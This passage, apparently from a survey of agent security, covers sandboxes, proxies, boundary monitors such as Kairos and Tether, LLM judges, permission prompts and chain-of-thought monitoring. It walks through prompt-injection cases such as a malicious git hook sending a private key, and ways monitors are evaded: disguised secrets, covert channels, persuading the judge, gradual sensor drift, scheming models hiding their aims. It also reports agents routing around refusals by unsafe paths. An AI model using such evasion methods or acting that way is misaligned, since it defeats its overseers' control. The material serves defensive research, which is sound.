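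Commercial coding agents restrict their shells, but with exceptions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an optional sandbox in which the operating system limits shell commands and any processes they start. Local MCP servers and command hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically) run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules. Claude can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, with approval or under a rule that already allows it. Checking whether the sandbox covers every write to disk therefore requires reviewing the settings of each installation.

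### Moving the check to the edge of the environment

The remedy is to run the whole agent in an isolated environment and check what crosses its boundary, because scripts and tool calls have to cross it at the same points.

The environment may be a container or a virtual machine. Programs in a container share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let them escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which exposes less of the host to the programs inside. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one computer, shows why designers add such an environment even when they already check tool calls. Its file tools go through a checking layer, but its agents also start compilers, tests and shell scripts, so it also runs those processes in a sandbox.

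Network traffic usually leaves through an egress proxy, a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf and refuses those its policy doesn't allow. Proxies differ in how much they can read. The one in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) checks only the site's name, against a list that includes GitHub and several sources of software packages. It doesn't decrypt web traffic, so it can't tell whether the agent is downloading code from GitHub or publishing a secret there. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) decrypts the traffic and checks each request's site, path and method. The method indicates whether the request fetches or changes something. These checks allow finer rules, but the proxy becomes a more sensitive part of the trusted computing base because it handles all the agent's traffic in readable form.

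Finer rules still have to suit the task. *Avalon-M1* describes programming exercises in which agents repair faults in real projects. A public package service for the Go language offered later versions of those projects, so agents with access to it could download a version that might already contain the repair. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, compared frameworks for testing coding agents, including their own, and found none that fully prevents agents from misusing a service they are allowed to access.

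A proxy can also keep passwords away from the agent. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, a command can receive a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real password in requests to approved sites. The handbook calls this a grant of use. The agent can't copy the password into a message, but it can make any request the password permits at those sites, so it can still be a confused deputy.

### The semantic gap

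A drawback of moving the monitor outward is that it widens the semantic gap. The harness might receive "pay this invoice" with a payee and an amount at the tool call, while a monitor at the edge of the environment receives an encrypted or decrypted web request to a bank.

Ordinary software narrows the gap with layers, each of which makes the decisions it has the information to make. In an example from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, while the browser controls which cookies it sends to each website. But an agent turns an English sentence directly into commands, and no layer in between records what the sentence meant.

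Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that no existing operating system classifies operations as reversible, possible to compensate for, or irreversible, or requires stronger authorization for the irreversible ones. A hotel booking with free cancellation and a final payment can both appear to a network monitor as requests that change something on a server.

Zheng and colleagues collected instruction files for coding agents from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent did. Of these, 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or writing style, 38% depended on the contents of files, 29% on a single command, file access or connection, and 16% on the order of events or the movement of data. Among the rules about behavior that software could observe, 73.6% left out information that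 a monitor would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't name the command that runs the tests.

Their system, ActPlane, gets the missing information from the agent, which has already read the project. The agent translates an instruction into a precise rule, such as blocking any commit unless a named test command has succeeded. The operating system's kernel then enforces the rule on every process the agent starts, including any script that makes a commit. On a benchmark based on the study, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times more violations than the alternatives, including FIDES and a filter on tool calls. It slowed agents by 1.9%.

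An agent with a harmful aim could write weak rules. ActPlane therefore lets the user or operator load rules before the agent starts, and nothing the agent writes later can loosen them. Zheng and colleagues promise security only for those earlier rules and describe the agent's own rules as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. They also show that their system still has a semantic gap, because a rule about the program `git` doesn't apply to a different program that does the same job. The kernel still handles that program's file writes and connections, but it doesn't identify them as a commit.

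### How Kairos describes and judges an effect

Kairos, Hempel and colleagues' system, does not close the semantic gap when an action occurs but tries to compensate for it by waiting. It needs no changes to the agent, so it also works with closed-source products. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, with three channels to the outside. A file channel gives the agent access to the user's working folder, a network channel passes through a proxy that decrypts traffic, and a control channel carries the user's task in and the agent's answer out.

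Everything that crosses a channel becomes an event with five parts:

*e* = (*ch*, *dir*, *op*, *obj*, *v*)

Here *ch* is the channel, *dir* is the direction (in or out), *op* is the operation, *obj* is the path, address or person at the other end, and *v* is the content. The event doesn't record which tool or script caused it, or why. The monitor keeps the whole sequence of events and releases, refuses or defers each new effect. Deferring means holding the effect back while the agent continues.

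The choice begins with a policy that the operator writes in advance. The policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data, and the destinations that may receive such data. The monitor then works through three questions:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as its destination or the command it will run, come from a trusted source?
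3. May the destination receive the data in the effect?

If no rule forbids the effect and the last two answers are both yes, the monitor releases it. In symbols, let *T* be the values the agent has received from trusted sources, *G*(*e*) the values that steer the effect, ℓ(*e*) the highest sensitivity of any data the monitor recognises in it, and *clr*(*obj*) the clearance of its destination. The monitor releases an effect that no rule forbids if

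every *x* ∈ *G*(*e*) matches a value in *T*, and ℓ(*e*) ⊑ *clr*(*obj*)

In all other cases it defers the effect to what the paper calls a decision oracle, which can be a person, another program or a separate language model. The tests used a language model, which compared the effect with the user's task. The oracle can release effects that the policy deferred but can't overturn a refusal.

The monitor makes both checks by comparing text, because it can't trace a value through the model. A steering value counts as trusted if it equals a trusted value, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. An effect counts as sensitive if it contains a piece of known sensitive text. The monitor defers something harmless when it fails to recognise a trusted value, but it may let a secret out if it fails to recognise the secret.

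### Holding effects back

Deferral depends on what the agent needs next. Kairos keeps the real folder read-only and records file changes in a separate layer on top. The agent works with the combined view, so it can read and run files that don't yet exist in the real folder. If the oracle approves the changes, Kairos copies them into the real folder; otherwise, it deletes them.

When a request would change something on an outside server, Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. This works only if the agent doesn't need the real reply. Kairos can't do this for a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the page, so the oracle has to decide before the request goes out. Because Kairos holds and releases actions, it is an edit automaton, and it faces the limit that Ligatti and colleagues identified for actions whose replies the program needs.

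The repository hook shows why waiting helps. In the table, the policy doesn't list the site with Eve's guide, and it marks the location of Alice's private key as sensitive.

| Step | Event at the boundary | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant requests Eve's guide | Network, out, fetch, guide's address | Defer, but the oracle must decide at once |
| The assistant writes the hook | File, out, write, hook's path, text of the script | Defer, and keep the file in the provisional layer |
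| The commit runs the hook, which reads the key | File, in, read, key's path, the key | Record the key as sensitive |
| The hook contacts Eve's server | Network, out, send, server's address, the key | Refuse |
| The monitor settles the held changes | | The oracle discards the hook |

Kairos can wait to decide until the script has tried to send the key. A monitor that could only allow or refuse each action would have to decide at the second step, and would either block ordinary set-up work or leave Eve's script in Alice's folder.

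The refusal in the fourth step depends on the operator having written a rule against sending such data. Without that rule, the monitor would defer the request to the oracle for a decision, because neither the server nor the key passes the policy's checks. The record of sensitive data is also incomplete, because a program can read a password from the virtual machine's system disk without creating an event. That disk, which holds the agent's tools and credentials, lies outside the monitored channels.

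Discarding the hook restores the folder, but the assistant's conversation may still contain a stand-in reply for something that never happened. Kairos therefore tells the agent which effects it withheld and that the rest of the task still stands. The prototype can keep only one group of provisional changes open at a time. If another effect needs to be held, the oracle must first settle the open group, and it may have to do so before the decisive evidence has appeared.

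### What Kairos achieved in tests

The table compares Kairos with an undefended agent and two defences that work at the tool call, all tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. The figures are percentages from a single run of each configuration.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
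| Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| Kairos, strict | Close to full Kairos | 42.7 | 34.7 |
| Kairos | 2.7 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

In strict mode, Kairos refuses everything it would otherwise defer. Attack success stayed within the normal variation between runs, but the agent completed only half as many ordinary tasks. The policy therefore accounts for most of the protection, while deferral and the oracle restore the lost task completion. Outside strict mode, the agent with Kairos completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent when there were no attacks (85.1% against 82.7%), but that difference could easily be chance. Its lead was larger under attack, plausibly because an agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, and Kairos's notice includes an instruction to continue it.

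Longer, open-ended tasks were harder. On the benchmark AgentDyn, where the agent works out the steps as it goes, attack success was 1.7%, compared with a published 37.8% for an undefended agent. But under attack the agent completed 37.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps often depend on something the monitor is still holding.

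A third benchmark, AutoDojo, used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. This raised the attack success rate against Kairos to 8.8%, close to the 7.7% against Progent. The attacks that worked targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document, so the oracle treated the attacker's instructions as the user's. The rewriting model received only the result of each attempt, success or failure, and Hempel and colleagues expect an attacker who knows the oracle to do better.

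Kairos avoids much of the semantic gap in these benchmarks because their tools are simulated. The policy could state for each tool whether its action was reversible and which argument named the destination. A monitor at the edge of a real virtual machine can't rely on having that information. None of the benchmarks includes an attack built from individually legitimate steps, although deferral is meant to catch that kind of attack.

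In tests on the real virtual machine, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Calls to the oracle increased the token count by 17.7% in ordinary use and 33.6% under attack.

### Confinement without authorization

Hempel and colleagues claim that under confinement, every effect that leaves the environment passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor refuses. These guarantees don't depend on the model's motives or on the quality of the monitor's decisions, so they apply whether the agent is misled, faulty or deliberately looking for a way out.

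Authorization has no such guarantee, because an agent can defeat the text comparison by disguising a secret before sending it. Part of the protection would probably survive. The proxy needs the true address to make a connection, so even a hostile agent can't disguise where a request is going, and a request to an address from no trusted source still goes to the oracle. But the agent could send a disguised secret to a trusted address that has no clearance for it, or word its request to persuade the oracle.

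Confinement assumes that the three channels are the only ways out and that the host computer and the monitor work correctly. Kairos records but doesn't restrict the agent's traffic with the company that runs the model, so it also assumes that this company doesn't help the attacker. It further assumes that the agent can't break out of the virtual machine and that there are no covert channels.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use something the program can write and an outsider can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the customer's bill, with extra information hidden in them. Covert channels include the program's effect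 on how busy the machine is. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

A well-built monitor can provide covert channels. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically side effects of trusted software working properly. For instance, when a monitor lets an agent choose among permitted requests, the choice and its timing can carry information even if every request has harmless content. The designer can reduce how much information gets out by allowing fewer destinations or delaying requests, but both make the agent less useful. A misled model is unlikely to need covert channels while easier methods work. They matter more for a capable model with its own aim, particularly if an outside accomplice knows what to look for.

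*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other assumption, that the agent stays inside its virtual machine. In most designs, the monitor runs on the host, so an agent that takes over the host also takes over the monitor. Airlock puts the monitor in a second virtual machine and uses processor features to isolate the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has one device for files and one for network connections, and the monitor's machine operates both. Even an agent with full control of its own kernel has to send its file and network requests through these devices.

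Airlock also keeps a record in an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. The monitor's machine writes an entry there before opening each new encrypted web connection. An agent that takes over the monitor controls everything from then on, but it can't erase the earlier entries. File operations are much more frequent, so the monitor doesn't wait for the ledger to record them, and the last few seconds of those records can be lost.

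This protection cut the speed of data transfer between the two machines by 51% to 70%, although Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical tasks. No processor with the necessary features was on sale, so they measured speed on a board that imitates those features in software. The monitor's virtual machine runs a Linux kernel, which is part of the trusted computing base but is far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement of complete analysis. The researchers don't claim to remove all covert channels, and they treat misuse of outside services that the policy allows as out of scope.

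### What restrictions cost a coding agent

Tight boundaries also hinder legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues measured this in *Permission Denied* (2026) using Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds restrictions to existing tests of coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include compiling software and configuring servers. Each combination tried every task three times at each of three restriction levels.

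At the open level, the agent had administrator rights, could write anywhere and could reach the whole internet. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level, based on security controls published by the US standards agency NIST, combined three kinds of restriction:

- **Network.** All traffic went through a proxy that allowed a fixed list of 205 sites commonly used by developers, plus the site of the harness's own maker.
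- **Files.** The agent could write only to its working folders, temporary storage and a few settings folders. It could still read everything, so this limit prevented tampering but not snooping.
- **Privilege.** The agent ran as an ordinary user and had no way to regain administrator rights.

The operating system enforced the limits on every process the agents started. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so the agents encountered each one as an ordinary error.

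At the strictest level, every combination's share of successful attempts fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. The combination with Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success (7.1 points) and the largest increase in cost (167.3%). The one with GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost (16.0%), but its success fell by 18.0 points. With three attempts per task, small differences between the combinations mean little.

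Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the additional failures were attempts that ran out of time or ended in a wrong solution. Success barely changed on tasks where the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the restrictions, from 73.8% to 71.8%, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the rest. An organisation can therefore estimate much of the drop in success before running any agent, by checking whether the usual way of doing a job still works.

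Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code when the agent couldn't install them normally. The workarounds stayed within the rules, and a user with a legitimate task would want the agent to find them. But an agent that responds to errors by trying another route will also try any route the designer forgot to close.

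Boundary-Bench measures how much restrictions reduce agents' success, but not whether they would stop an attack. It also does not show how much of this reduction comes from unexplained errors. Zheng and colleagues argue that bare error messages confuse agents. ActPlane and Kairos both explain their refusals, and a monitor that did the same might reduce success less than Boundary-Bench's monitor, which gives no explanation.

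### Joining checks on meaning with checks on system calls

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose to use a check on tool calls to set the limits for a check on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. AgentKernel is a design for a security layer between agents and the operating system, and it handles each tool call in four stages:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with the agent's permissions. The developer, the operator and the current context each supply a set of permissions, and the agent gets only what all three allow: *S*<sub>eff</sub> = *S*<sub>dev</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ops</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ctx</sub>.
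2. If the rules can't settle an ambiguous or high-impact call, a language model judges whether it fits the user's goal and may ask a person to confirm.
3. A trusted program lists the file paths and network addresses that this call may use and installs the list in the kernel before the tool starts. The list applies to every process the tool creates, and the trusted program pauses any process that goes beyond it.
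4. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares a record of what happened with the agent's stated plan. This can expose extra steps, as well as actions that the model claims to have taken but didn't.

Alice's request to commit her changes needs access to the project folder but not to any outside server. If the list allows only that access, the hook inherits the restriction when the commit starts it, and the kernel blocks the hook's connection to Eve's server. Nobody has to recognise the hook as malicious, because the restriction is based on what a commit needs.

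The method works less well when the tool is a general shell. A set-up script may need access to several package sites and large parts of the project folder, and the trusted program has to list what is permitted before the script runs. A broad list leaves room for harm, but a narrow one blocks legitimate work, as in Boundary-Bench. The list also restricts only which sites and folders the script can use, so an agent could still send the wrong data to a permitted site unless an earlier stage blocked it.

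Zou and colleagues support the design with arguments rather than experiments, and haven't yet formally proved its guarantees. The third stage relies on eBPF, a way of running small checking programs inside the Linux kernel, so other operating systems need a substitute. It also assumes the host's kernel is sound, whereas Kairos gives the agent a separate kernel inside a virtual machine. The whole design requires the agent to reach its model, tools and storage only through AgentKernel's interfaces. If the agent keeps a password or direct connection that bypasses them, AgentKernel can't check everything the agent does. Zou and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to prevent this.

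## Who decides at the chokepoint: rules, models and people

Even when every action passes through a chokepoint, something there has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Developers use written rules, a second language model or a person for this, and many products combine them.

| Decider | Information it has | Speed | Common mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Labels, counts, destinations and other recorded facts | Usually a few milliseconds or less | Allowing harm that nobody thought to forbid, and blocking harmless exceptions |
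| Judging model | The user's request, the action and any other text it receives | One or two model calls | Misjudging what the user agreed to, or following an attacker's text |
| Person | The prompt on the screen and their own knowledge of the task | However long they take to respond | Approving out of habit |

### Rules that keep track of earlier calls

Two systems from 2026, Agenra and Tether, have monitors written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. This lets their designers prove theorems about the code that checks the agent's calls.

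Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an agent that has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The application sets the conditions before the agent starts. The recipient must be the address that a particular directory lookup returned, the agent gets one attempt, and the text must come from Sanitize, a function that picks out the public fields. The last condition is a single line of policy:

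`origin report_body {via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize}`

The monitor records which call produced each stored value, and the agent refers to values by name, so it can't pass off the private report as the sanitized one. The monitor would refuse even identical text if another tool had produced it. The monitor also counts the one allowed attempt as used before it runs the mail tool. If the tool reports an error, the agent can't retry, because the message may have been sent anyway.

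Changing limits like this can easily introduce mistakes. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B and the next allows a single deletion of file A, so the agent can delete A and then B. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. This breaks that legitimate task, because the monitor counts the deletion of A against the first permission that fits, which leaves none for B. It also lets the agent delete A twice, which was forbidden. Agenra checks such changes for broken tasks. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that didn't. Safety needs a separate check, because raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two breaks nothing but allows a second message.

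Tether applies rules with memory to agents that use a shell. In its main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor should refuse the second. A simplified version of the rule is:

`on uploadNet(src, dest) if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public then allow else deny`

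Here σ[src, content] is the label on the contents of the file. The copy changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive, so the same command now fails the test. Tether detects the copy by running each command on a disposable layer over the real files and recording its system calls. It keeps the changes only if the policy allows everything the command did. System calls don't show which data a program used, so Tether treats whatever a program writes as if it may contain anything the program has read.

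The policy that *Tether* tests has 24 rules, too many to check by eye. The researchers therefore proved seven statements about it, such as that secret data never leaves the local network. Each statement defines a bad state. Let *exec*(*S*₀, *a*) be the state that results when the monitor starts from *S*₀ and the agent carries out a list *a* of permitted actions. The theorem is then

∀*a* : ¬*bad*(*exec*(*S*₀, *a*))

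No sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to the bad state. A monitor can enforce this guarantee by watching a single run because it is a safety property.

### What a proof leaves out

These proofs check the monitor against its policy, and neither the monitor nor the policy contains a record of what the user wanted. The first version of the policy for Alice's report had no rule about Sanitize, so the monitor, working correctly, let the agent send her any text labelled as public. With that rule added, the agent could still run an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result, so the policy needed another rule about what goes into Sanitize. As Shivakumar and colleagues put it, "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule". The proof can't reveal such an omission, though a separate test of the finished task might.

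The proofs also depend on code they don't cover. Tether's theorems concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", which ordinary software has to infer from system calls. When the researchers tested an early version with an adversarial agent, 40% of the agent's attacks succeeded, partly because the software overlooked some ways of giving a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none of the attacks succeeded.

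Refusing bad actions also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they switched to other unsafe routes. Only one study has measured this so far, but agents in other tests also respond to refusals by trying something else.

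### Checking an action against a machine

Agenra and Tether judge an action by where its data came from and where it is going. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, check whether an action makes sense given the physical state of a machine. Their agent reads engine sensors, looks up maintenance procedures and issues work orders. A separate program estimates how many more cycles the engine will last, with a range of uncertainty around the estimate. A fixed rule turns that range into a decision:

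- If the top of the range is below 25 cycles, maintain the engine now.
- If the bottom of the range is above 60 cycles, do nothing.
- Otherwise, inspect it.

In one example, the estimate is 70 cycles, with a range of 42.1 to 97.9. A forged service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate maintenance. The work order still lists the estimate as 70 cycles, so a check on that number would pass it. ConfGuard rejects the order because its rule gives "inspect" for that range instead. The bulletin can't change the range, because the program that calculates it reads only the sensors.

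An attacker might tamper with the sensors instead. To catch this, ConfGuard projects the engine's recent remaining-life estimates forward and calls in a person if the new estimate is too far off. This works because an engine's remaining life doesn't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. With Qwen3-14B as the agent's model, ConfGuard cut the success rate of sensor tampering from 54% to 12%. A monitor that checked only tool permissions and the origin of data left it at 54%, because the false reading's origin looked normal.

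A patient attacker can get past ConfGuard by shifting the estimate a little at a time, because each accepted reading moves the baseline for the next. In a simulation, an idealised attacker of this kind caused false alarms on 64% of readings from healthy engines. ConfGuard also doesn't check whether the order names the right part, though the monitor for data origins caught attacks that exploited this.

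ConfGuard's standard comes from physics, so it holds whatever the user or the attacker writes. Most office work has no such standard. Physics doesn't determine which colleague should receive a report, for example, so the rules have to come from what people say they want.

### Turning a request into a policy

Users give agents a new task in ordinary language each time, and nobody is available to write a formal policy for each one. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the policy would ideally allow exactly the actions that the request allows, in every situation the agent could reach. But users rarely specify what counts as "sensitive" or which sites are trusted. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, any automatic check that the policy matches the request can only be probably right. The paper calls for methods of translating requests into policies with a known limit on how far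 the policy can differ from the request, but nobody has one yet.

Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark in which language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language and preserved the meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models probably do better. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) finds that the main difficulty is interpreting the request, not writing the code. A direct translation may omit a prohibition, and the resulting policy will still run without errors.

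Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into code. Ordinary software checked the result for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and another model judged whether it matched the original text. Other researchers had coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand, and the model's version covered more. But when Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks that obeyed the hand-coded rules, the model's version blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before making a change. An agent working under the policy from the start might learn to do both, but Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks it could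 complete.

If a model writes the policy that governs it, an injected instruction could make it grant itself more authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out this circularity and lists some ways to avoid it. The system could show the user a readable list of permissions to approve or narrow, but this demands the user's attention. Developers could approve templates for common tasks in advance, but this makes the system less flexible. Researchers could work out a formal meaning for requests in ordinary language, but this option is the furthest from practical use.

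Other proposals let a model write the policy and then verify the result. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary runs and past attacks. A solver then searches for cases where the rules would break a fixed security requirement, and the system deploys the rules only if the solver finds none. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates a policy as program code, along with conditions that the code must provably meet. Both methods check the policy against formal requirements, which someone still has to get right. VeriGuard derives the code and the conditions from the same request, so a misreading of that request could affect both.

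*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) checks for such misreadings by asking a model whether the original sentence states each extracted rule. The researchers inserted 650 errors, such as the wrong person or a prohibition in place of a permission, and the model found 94.6% of them. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to spot. The check also can't detect when the original text left out a rule.

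### Models that judge other models

A judging model can compare an action with the user's request, so it doesn't need a policy for every case. For example, it may recognise that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting everyone else's work. However, a judge that reads an attacker's web page can be manipulated by the same injection as the agent. It also has no precise specification, so nobody can prove which actions it will refuse.

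One remedy is to limit what the judge reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's other text. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the judge doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the call that would send the passwords and can check it against what the user asked for. Leaving out the agent's explanations also stops the agent from using them to persuade the judge, which matters most if the agent has an aim of its own. But the judge also loses useful context. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

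Fixed rules settle the easy cases before the judge is involved. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without asking, while shell commands and web requests generally go to the judge. The judge first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic measured the effect of the second look:

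| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The set of real unwanted actions had only 52 cases, so the 17% figure is rough. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

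Codex leaves even less to its reviewing model, which considers only requests to act outside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In a typical sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises users to adjust the sandbox first, instead of instructing the reviewer to approve them.

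The judge's mistakes do less harm if it decides only the cases that the rules leave open. In Kairos, for example, the decision oracle can't overturn a refusal, so an attacker who fools it still can't do anything a rule forbids. But the judge also can't help with actions that the rules already allow. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't protect against a scheming model, meaning one that hides its aims. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. Testers also misled the reviewer into approving actions it should have refused.

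*Tether* compares rules with a judge on the same 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless recorded runs of coding agents. The judge was Claude Code's auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5.

| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode with its standard rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy as instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden in scripts and sometimes gave different answers about the same run. The comparison favours Tether, though, because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and the researchers had refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks. They also estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judge that understands content. If an agent is allowed to edit a file, no rule about data flow will stop it from adding malicious code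 to it.

Tests of a whole product can make it hard to see what the judge contributes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to make 720 injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the judge had almost nothing left to stop. The judge's value is clearer in the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

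### What people approve

A person knows what they meant by a request, which no rule or model can be sure of, but this knowledge helps only if they read the permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell with fatigue, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have had less reason to be careful than developers working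 on their own code, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is large enough that neither is likely to explain it.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must be about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they show that users read and judge plans. A plan also gives them context that a single shell command lacks. However, the agent may later do things the plan didn't mention.

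The scope of an approval also matters. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a user can approve one action or a whole type of action for the rest of the session. Approving a type means fewer prompts but covers actions the user hasn't seen. Agenra has a stricter option, in which an approval applies to one exact call and works once. If the agent edits the message after a person approves it, the approval no longer counts.

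Frequent permission prompts also lead people to remove the chokepoint. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI had also approved every command beginning with "python".

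Both companies responded in 2026 by moving routine decisions from people to models. Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March, and OpenAI released Auto-review in April. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so the judge reviews the commands that rule would have allowed.

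People now mostly decide the cases the model can't resolve. After a refusal, Claude usually looks for a safer approach, and Claude Code resumes asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that a person review each action for high-stakes changes to live systems.

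## Reasoning that has to be written down

Claude Code's judging model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, but other monitors read the agent's chain of thought, which can reveal a harmful purpose before the agent acts. This monitoring doesn't achieve complete mediation, because a model can do some of its thinking without writing it down.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that the design of today's models closes part of this gap. If a plan takes enough step-by-step thinking, the model has to write some of that thinking down, because it has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results.

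### Why long calculations leave text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network runs a forward pass, in which numbers representing the text so far move up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens, but its own results cannot move back down. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and starts the next forward pass at the bottom layer.

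Suppose each layer of a 26-layer model can do one step of a problem, and the problem takes a hundred steps that each need the previous result. The model can do at most 26 steps in one pass. To go further, it has to write text that records its progress and read that text at the first layer of the next pass. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, like the paper a person uses for long division.

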